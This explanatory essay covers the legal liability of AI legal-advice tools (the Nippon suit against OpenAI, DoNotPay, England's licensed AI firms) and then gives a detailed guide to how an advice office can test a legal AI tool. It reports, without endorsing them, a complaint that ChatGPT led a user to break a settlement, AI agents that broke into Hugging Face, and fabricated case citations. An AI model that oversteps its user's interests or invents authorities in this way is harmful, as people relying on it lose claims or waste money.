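Nippon accuses OpenAI of practising law without a license, inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement and assisting her abuse of the courts. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case (Mealey's, *OpenAI*, 2026), arguing that ChatGPT is a tool and not a person. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

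Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice but also describes it as a program that predicts words and cannot know or intend anything. The two positions are compatible, since a legal textbook also helps people without intending anything. But ChatGPT, unlike a textbook, can read a woman's letters from her lawyer and comment on her case. Nippon replies that the relevant knowledge and intent are OpenAI's, as shown by how the company trained the model and monitored its use. Nippon also cites OpenAI's report on the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

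A 1917 Illinois law forbids corporations to provide legal services. Kalish considers it the obvious fit for Nippon's case, but Nippon relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. The judge could therefore rule for OpenAI on a narrow point without deciding whether chatbots may give legal advice.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's terms did not prohibit users from seeking tailored legal advice until 29 October 2025, after most of the events. An OpenAI executive, Karan Singhal, said at the time that the rule was not new and that ChatGPT would behave as before. A ban in the terms is a weak safeguard if the chatbot still answers, as chatbots often did in the tests by Escher and colleagues.

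Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026) argues that the case is about product design, because the harm came from how the chatbot was built to respond rather than from a hallucination. This is persuasive about the main events, since ChatGPT could have encouraged a hopeless lawsuit even if it had cited only real cases. But the plaintiff, Nippon, is the user's opponent and wants to recover its legal costs. Its victory would not establish that a user such as Dela Torre or Nadia can claim for bad advice.

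Legislatures can also settle the issue faster than courts. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned the sale of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms, as unlicensed practice of law. The state legislature soon exempted such software if it carried a clear statement that it was no substitute for a lawyer. In 2026, by contrast, New York legislators considered a bill that would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals and let affected users sue.

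### The order against DoNotPay

Consumer protection law restricts what a company may claim about its product, whether or not the product counts as practising law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world’s first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, alleged that the company had neither tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer nor employed lawyers to check its legal features.

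The FTC (2025) announced a final order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, DoNotPay also needs adequate evidence before it can claim in its advertising that the service does a lawyer's job as well as a human. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

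The order requires a company to test its product only if it advertises a comparison with lawyers. It also does not compensate people for lost claims. If DoNotPay had given Nadia the wrong deadline, her share of $193,000 divided among three years of subscribers would have been far less than her $20,000.

### Licensed AI firms in England

English law instead reserves only certain activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorized people. Giving general legal advice is not one of them, so a chatbot can explain overtime law to an English user without a license, though a company would need one to run the user's court case.

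In 2025, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) for England and Wales authorized Garfield.Law, which it called its first purely AI-based firm. Garfield.Law helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its system cannot suggest case law, which removes the risk of invented cases, the most notorious kind of hallucination, and it takes no step without the client's approval. Named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry insurance.

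If a firm like this gave Nadia a wrong deadline, she could bring an ordinary negligence claim against an insured law firm, which is much better than a $100 liability cap. The service is narrow, though. Philip Young, a co-founder, explains in *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) that a conventional rule-based program has overall control and the language model works within it. Such a program can apply the same limitation rule correctly every time, as long as someone has entered the right rule and its exceptions.

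In February 2026 the SRA authorized a second AI firm, LawFairy, for immigration work. Sönke Lund, a lawyer who chairs an International Bar Association group on AI, told Thomas that such systems may fail to recognize facts that trigger an exception missing from their rules. Such a system could miss Nadia's one-year limit, which is an exception to the usual six years. Lund also doubts that complaints procedures are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised any judgment. Young, however, thinks human review may soon be more of a risk than a benefit, because lawyers rarely need to correct Garfield's work. That would be a good reason to review less if the corrections were all minor, but a single correction that prevents a missed deadline could matter more than a hundred improvements in wording.

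Thomas reports that no other country had followed England's approach by April 2026, although Utah and Arizona allow some new kinds of legal service provider and several Canadian provinces let companies test services under supervision.

### Access to justice and consumer protection

One argument for permitting these services is that most low-income Americans with a serious civil legal problem would not otherwise have a lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little legal help or none for 92% of these problems. Paul Philip, then head of the SRA, argued when approving Garfield that regulators "cannot afford to pull up the drawbridge" on innovations that could help people who lack legal help.

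Suppose 100 workers have overtime claims like Nadia's and no lawyer. Without advice, 30 would miss the one-year deadline. If all 100 ask a chatbot that is right 90% of the time and act on its answer, only 10 would miss it. These numbers are invented to illustrate how a tool that makes serious mistakes can still leave people better off as a group. In this example, if chatbots were banned from giving legal advice, 20 more workers would lose their claims.

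The case for restriction starts with the other 10, some of whom would have sued in time if they had never asked. Lay people cannot easily tell that an answer is wrong, and in British experiments by Schneiders and colleagues, they were as willing to act on AI advice as on a lawyer's, even when they knew its source. Licensing exists partly to protect people in this position, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) argues. The Illinois Supreme Court defended it in 1841 as protection against the "unskillfulness of pretenders". A popular chatbot can also repeat one mistake to thousands of people. Opponents such as Nippon then have to pay lawyers to answer hopeless claims.

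Lawyers also benefit from licensing, because it keeps out competitors. Kalish traces the laws that bar corporations from practicing law to a time when companies had begun to take over legal work. That history is a reason to ask for evidence that a restriction protects clients, but the risk to clients may still be real.

Making developers pay for every wrong answer would compensate the users who were harmed, but it could also end the service. If 10 of 100 users each lose a claim worth $14,000, the total is $140,000, or $1,400 per user. No free chatbot could afford that, and the developer would probably make it refuse questions about deadlines. At an error rate of 1%, the cost falls to $140 per user, which is still too much for a free service but less than most lawyers charge for an hour.

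Full liability therefore suits a paid service for a narrow task, where the provider can reduce errors and insure against those that remain. Garfield already works this way. Full liability is much harder to apply to the free general-purpose chatbots that people without a lawyer are likely to try first. A more realistic duty for these chatbots would be to ask where the user lives and what kind of claim they have before giving a deadline, and to link to the official rule so that the user can check it.

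## How to test a legal AI tool for one jurisdiction before using it

Williams argues in *From Process to Evidence* that lawyers in New York must understand the limits of any AI tool they use, but that nobody has measured those limits for most legal tasks. The argument is based on the rules, bar reports and training materials that govern AI in the state's courts. One training course tells lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. A bar association report tells legal aid groups to track their own error rates. The state bar's AI committee tells lawyers to vet tools for reliability, though it concedes that independent benchmarks are not available. A legal aid group's general counsel wanted to know how well AI communicates with clients, but had to rely on medical studies because there were no legal ones.

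Williams finds procedures such as written policies, training courses and human review in place of the missing figures. An office can document that it followed all these procedures without learning how often its tool is wrong.

Accuracy varies so much between places that no national figure could replace small tests by individual offices. Williams also counts these tests among the poor substitutes, because each office does them differently, on whatever documents are at hand, and nobody shares the results. That criticism is fair for many of them, and the remedy is to make local tests better and easier to share.

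### Defining the task

Suppose the housing charity in Easton, the invented province, wants its advisers to use a research tool to draft replies to private tenants about repairs, rent and eviction. Before testing the tool, it should write down this intended use, including who will read the answers. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend different tests for different users, since a lawyer knows to check whether a case is still good law and a tenant may not. If the charity later offers the tool to tenants on its website, it needs a new test.

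The charity also has to record the exact product version, the settings, the date of the legal database and any standing instructions sent to the model with each question. Changing these can greatly affect the results, as People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) shows. The school, a nonprofit that explains the law to the public in British Columbia, tested seven configurations of its chatbot Beagle+ on the same 42 questions in autumn 2023. Three lawyers rated the answers for safety (accuracy on points that affect someone's rights or next steps) and for value to the user. The table shows four of the seven configurations.

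| Configuration and date in 2023 | Safe | Unsafe | Very unsafe | Very valuable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, first instructions, 28 September | 35 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, second instructions, 27 October | 41 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4, third instructions, 6 November | 40 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-4-turbo, third instructions, 9 November | 41 | 0 | 1 | 25 |

The third set of instructions required the chatbot to link to its sources and write at a grade 8 level. With these instructions and a newer model, the number of very valuable answers rose from 1 to 25 in two weeks.

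### Collecting the questions

The People's Law School chose hard questions from real people, because chatbots almost always handle easy ones well. Eight were high-risk questions that its websites answer fully, 17 were questions its websites do not answer, and five needed up-to-date law. The other 12 came from recent conversations and broadened the range of topics.

A set like this is good for finding weaknesses, but it can't show how often ordinary users get a bad answer, so the Easton charity needs two sets. For the first, it draws 100 questions at random from last year's enquiries and removes names and addresses, but doesn't correct the tenants' wording or spelling or fill in missing facts. The second has 50 questions that its lawyers wrote to be difficult. The charity should score the two sets separately, because a combined error rate wouldn't describe either one. If the tool made serious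 errors on 4 of the random questions and 15 of the difficult ones, the separate rates would be 4% and 30%, but the combined rate would be 12.7%.

The difficult set could include these kinds of question:

| Kind | Invented example | A good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recent amendment | A landlord served notice a week before a longer notice period took effect | Applies the old period |
| Conflicting authority | Two courts of equal rank disagree on whether mould counts as disrepair | Reports the conflict |
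| False premise | "How much rent can I hold back for a repair I paid for?" | Explains that Easton tenants need an order first |
| Near miss | The same eviction question from a tenant and from a lodger | Gives each the rule that applies |
| Better-known foreign rule | A point on which Weston's law differs | Gives Easton's rule |
| No authority | A point on which the charity's lawyers found nothing | Reports that it found nothing |

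Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend pairing each question with a nearly identical one that changes a single fact, such as the date or the type of party. They also advise keeping a dated copy of every source. If the law changes, the old question can then still test knowledge of past law.

The test should include several questions that check whether the tool wrongly applies foreign rules. In 2025 the law firm Allens tested general-purpose models on Australian law, and one question was about how to interpret a gene-editing patent. Nearly all the answers mentioned the "doctrine of equivalents", which is part of patent law in some other countries but not in Australia. Some cited made-up Australian cases to support it.

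An office that controls its own database can adapt Demir's method to create questions the database can't answer. The office removes the document that answers a question, then checks whether the tool reports a gap or cites the closest remaining document. Demir thinks evaluations should report wrong citations and unnecessary refusals separately. If only wrong citations were counted, a tool that refused every question would get a perfect score.

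### Writing and grading the answers

Local lawyers should write the reference answers before they see the tool's answers, or they may be too willing to accept what it wrote. Each reference answer should list the points that a good reply must contain, so that graders can count how many are missing from the tool's answer.

Britain's Government Digital Service does something similar with GOV.UK Chat, its chatbot for official guidance. It assesses completeness separately from accuracy (*Developing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). It reports that the answers it marked as inaccurate had often dealt with only part of the question (*5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

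Graders should not know who or what wrote each answer. The charity can mix the tool's answers with some from its own advisers, all in the same plain format. This also reveals the advisers' error rate, which the charity needs for a fair comparison. Two lawyers grade each answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. If the two disagree because the law is unsettled, Taranukhin and Shwartz advise recording the disagreement. A language model can do some of the grading more cheaply, but Taranukhin and Shwartz warn that automated graders are prone to the same failures as the tools they grade. A lawyer should therefore confirm the grades on high-risk points.

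A single score can hide a dangerous answer. Allens gave up to 5 marks for substance, 3 for citations and 2 for clarity. Linklaters' *UK*, a test of English law, divided the marks the same way. Under the Allens scheme, an answer with one invented citation gets zero for citations but would still score 7 out of 10 if it were clear and otherwise correct.

Taranukhin and Shwartz instead grade claims by risk. High-risk claims include those about deadlines, eligibility, losing a home, detention and immigration status. Medium-risk claims may affect how someone plans or prepares documents, and low-risk claims give background. If an answer to a high-risk question states an unsupported deadline as settled law, it gets zero for how it responded, however useful the rest is.

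Considering how unsafe the answers were could have changed the choice between two versions of Beagle+ that were given the same instructions and tested on 42 questions. The GPT-4-turbo version gave 41 safe answers and one very unsafe answer. The GPT-4 version gave 40 safe answers, and neither of the other two was very unsafe. With so few questions, this difference in severity may be luck, but an office that counted only the safe answers would miss it.

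### How many questions are enough

If the tool makes no serious errors on the 100 random questions, the charity can rule out only serious error rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. A tool with a true serious error rate of p has a (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ chance of making no serious errors on 100 questions, and that chance drops to 5% when p is about 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a test with no serious errors is 3 divided by the number of questions.

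| Serious errors found | True rate compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 in 16 | up to 17% |
| 0 in 42 | up to 6.9% |
| 0 in 100 | up to 3% |
| 0 in 300 | up to 1% |
| 5 in 100 | 1.6% to 11.3% |

A team at Alaska's state courts wrote 91 questions to test AVA, a chatbot about probate, the court process for transferring a dead person's property. The team graded the answers and had the developer correct the chatbot. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026) reports that this took too long, so the team cut the list to 16 questions, including some that AVA had got wrong, some complicated ones and some basic ones. (Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026) gives the number as 15.) The short list is a sensible way to check whether an update has brought back an old mistake. But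 even a perfect score on 16 random questions would be compatible with an error rate of 17%, and the team did not choose these at random.

Comparing two tools also takes more questions than a quick trial provides. In the 2024 Stanford study, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 17% of answers and Westlaw's tool in 33%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 114 questions for each tool. The formula is

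n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and p̄ is their average. Telling a 5% tool from a 10% tool takes about 435 questions each. Both tools can answer the same questions, so the lawyers have to write only one set of reference answers.

A model's answers to the same question vary, so Allens asked every model each of its 30 questions three times. But 90 answers to 30 questions contain less information than answers to 90 different questions. If the results for the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 90 answers contain about as much information as 45 independent ones (90 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5)).

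These ranges account only for chance, so the true uncertainty is wider. For example, the People's Law School revised its instructions between rounds but used the same 42 questions each time, so its last scores may be somewhat too good. Demir avoided this problem by choosing settings on a random 30% of the questions and reporting results on the other 70%.

### Whether statistics apply to a single document

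Williams doubts that this kind of statistics applies to generated text. A generated brief is one particular piece of writing, "not a sample from a space of writings", so a judgment about one brief does not carry over to the next.

The Easton charity is sampling its tenants' questions to learn how often the tool fails on questions of that kind. An error rate can't show whether a particular memo is correct, but it can still be informative, just as a drug trial can show how often a drug works even though every patient is unique. Williams also wants someone to measure failure rates for each legal task, which would be pointless if such rates had no meaning.

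The objection limits what an error rate can justify. A low rate can help the charity decide whether to adopt the tool and where to check most closely, but lawyers still need to read a case before citing it. The rate is also not a good guide if next year's questions differ from last year's, or if lawyers cannot agree on what counts as an error.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Testing may still be necessary when someone checks every answer, because reviewers can miss errors. If 10% of answers are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, 2% of all answers still go out with an error (0.10 × 0.20), or 20 in every 1,000.

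The charity can measure how often its advisers catch errors by planting known errors in drafts sent to them in the usual way. It should tell the advisers that this will happen, but not when, and correct any errors they miss before a tenant sees the reply. It also has to count the good drafts they reject, because an adviser who rejected everything would catch every error.

A small test gives only a rough estimate here too. If the advisers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from 56% to 94%. If 10% of drafts are wrong, between 0.6% and 4.4% of all answers would still be wrong after the advisers' review.

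An average catch rate can also hide a weakness. Suppose that 100 answers include 2 with fabricated citations, 5 that are misgrounded and 3 with omissions, and that advisers catch 95%, 80% and 25% of these respectively. On average, 3.35 errors get through, and two-thirds of them are omissions. The numbers are invented to illustrate how even diligent advisers can miss the errors that are hardest to see. An office that knows its advisers tend to miss omissions can spend less time on citation format and more on searching for missing authorities.

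A British government pilot of a tool that summarized asylum interviews for the officials who decide claims left this step out. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that, in two eight-week phases in 2024, officials who used the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. In a sample of decisions checked for quality, the two groups did similarly well.

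But specialists had reviewed every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot could not show whether officials would have noticed the faults. To use the tool more widely, the Home Office would have to either keep this screening and weigh the specialists' time against the 23 minutes, or let faulty summaries reach officials. The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each point came from, which made them harder to check. None of the interviewed officials thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but people may not notice such an influence.

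### Setting a threshold

The charity should set its threshold before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever score the tool gets. Suppose it will tolerate a serious error in at most 1% of the replies it sends, and its advisers catch 80% of serious errors. Then at most 5% of the tool's drafts can contain a serious error. To show with 95% confidence that the tool meets this limit, the charity needs the tool to answer 59 questions without a serious error, 93 with no more than one, or 124 with no more than two.

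Short tests also often reject good tools. A tool with a true serious-error rate of 2% would get through 59 questions without a serious error only 30% of the time. It would pass the 124-question version about 55% of the time.

No test can show that a legal AI tool is "100% accurate", which is what Stacey Marz, the administrative director of Alaska's courts, told NBC News a project like AVA needs to be. Schwarcz asks the more useful question of whether people do better with the tool than without it. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a randomized trial and a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles that evaluated a chatbot for caseworkers who help people claim public benefits. The chatbot improved the caseworkers' accuracy by an average of 40%, with the largest gains on the most difficult cases, though they tended to use it less over time.

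The office should set the threshold, not the vendor, because the office and its clients bear the consequences of a wrong answer. Demir likewise argues that the lawyer or firm should decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Pilots, monitoring and retesting

If the tool passes, the charity can let a few advisers try it on real cases while someone checks every answer. Citizens Advice, a network of British advice charities, tested its assistant Caddy this way. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab, the pilot lasted four to six weeks in six local offices, and a supervisor had to review every answer.

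Pilots produce useful figures about time, but these are easy to mistake for measures of accuracy. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* reports that advisers tried a tool on more than 500 letters that confirm debt advice. More than 45% needed no changes, and another 47% needed only minor edits. As Williams points out, a high acceptance rate may mean the tool is reliable or the reviewers are lenient. Planting errors in some of the letters would show which explanation is right.

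In the largest pilots here, more than 10,000 people asked GOV.UK Chat about 26,000 questions. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest tests to 90%, and that the chatbot now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. It released the chatbot to all users of the GOV.UK app in May 2026. GOV.UK Chat gives official guidance, not advice on a person's legal position, so these figures may not apply to a legal tool.

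The 90% is also an average across all topics. Staff reviewed answers to 1,338 questions from the second pilot, which is enough to estimate overall accuracy to within about two percentage points. But if only 50 of those answers had been about visas, and 45 of them had been right, the tool's true accuracy on visas could be from 78% to 97%. A legal office should therefore collect extra questions on the topics where mistakes do the most harm.

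After launch, someone has to keep reading the tool's answers. Lawyers at the People's Law School at first reviewed every Beagle+ conversation, then tried software that assesses answers alongside the lawyers, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+ is generating attention*. An office that reads only the answers its software flags will miss the errors the software misses, so it should also read some at random. If the rate of serious errors rose to 10%, an office reading 25 random answers a month would find at least one such error in 93% of months. At a rate of 2%, it would still find one in 40% of months, so a single error is a reason to read more answers but doesn't prove that the tool has got worse.

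User ratings are a poor substitute for this reading. In 2024, 79% of Beagle+ users said it was helpful, according to People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice*. In a national survey, 77% of people had said the same of legal professionals. But someone given a wrong deadline may not find out until long after rating the answer.

The charity should repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, anyone changes the database or instructions, or the law changes. If the legislature amends the Tenancy Act, the lawyers have to update the reference answers first, or they will mark correct answers as wrong. They should also compare the results with those of the previous test question by question, since a change can fix one error and introduce another without affecting the total score.

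### Small offices and fast-changing models

A small office may not have time for all this. Taranukhin and Shwartz's estimate for their detailed scheme works out to 30 to 60 minutes of expert time per question. At that rate, the charity's 150 questions would take 75 to 150 hours, not counting any second grading.

Almost all the cost of testing is lawyers' time. In one setup, 20 AVA queries cost about 11 cents, so running all 91 test questions would cost about 50 cents.

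An office that can spare only two or three days can still test 20 questions. If a tool makes serious errors in 20% of its answers, there is a 99% chance that at least one will appear in the test. A short test can therefore reveal that a tool is bad, but passing it does not prove the tool is good. An office that cannot manage this test should use AI only for work it can check in full.

The charity can reuse its test questions even if the model changes before the test is finished. The People's Law School tested its seven published configurations in six weeks by using the same 42 questions each time. Linklaters also reused its 50 questions on English law. The best model scored 4.4 out of 10 in October 2023, and OpenAI's o1 scored 6.4 in the second round. Testing only once would be a waste, because the results soon go out of date. The charity should also ask its vendor to announce model changes,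 so that it knows when to retest.

### Shared test sets

Offices could share much of the testing. Williams proposes public benchmarks that are kept up to date, in addition to tests that offices can run on their own private data. Each result would be published with the task, jurisdiction and tool version, so that other offices could judge whether it applied to them. This would do much to solve the problem of small tests that can't be compared.

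Parts of such a system already exist. The People's Law School has published its 42 questions with ideal answers and grades. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *AI & Access to Justice Initiative* is developing common criteria for grading AI answers to legal questions and recruiting housing law experts to assess answers about landlords and tenants. A charity in Weston could reuse Easton's questions and grading rules, but its lawyers would have to write new answers.

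Publishing a test also weakens it, because developers may train later models on the questions. Speakers on a January 2026 panel recommended keeping the main test set private and exchanging examples with trusted partners elsewhere, according to Citizen Portal's *Legal-tech panel lays out practical testing methods for AI* (2026), an AI-written summary. Vals AI built a test from recent Canadian cases that the models had probably not seen, and has since archived it. Offices could publish their grading rules and a few sample questions, and add new private questions each year.

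### When delay does harm

Testing takes time, and people without a lawyer may need help now. More than 6,000 people used Beagle+ in 2024. If the school had waited another year to release it, many of them might have asked a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had tested on British Columbia's law.

Alaska's experience supports this objection. AVA was supposed to take three months and took more than 15. The team spent some of that time removing condolences that annoyed grieving users, and some correcting real errors. When asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. A wrong answer about which form to file could have harmed a family far more. The team also scaled back its original aim of matching what the court's human helpers do.

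An office can start using a tool sooner by releasing it first for the topics that passed the test and having an adviser review its answers on other topics before clients see them. The office should compare the tool with the help people would otherwise get, so it can accept a lower threshold for a tool that serves people with no other help than for one that replaces an experienced adviser. Even then, it should not let the tool give eviction deadlines until it has tested them, because a tenant who acts on a wrong deadline may be worse off than one who got no answer.

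A gradual release can also produce better evidence than a test before launch. The Centre for Homelessness Impact is running a randomized trial of a chatbot that gives housing advice and drafts letters to landlords and councils. The trial measures whether the chatbot reduces the number of cases in which a council owes someone help with homelessness.
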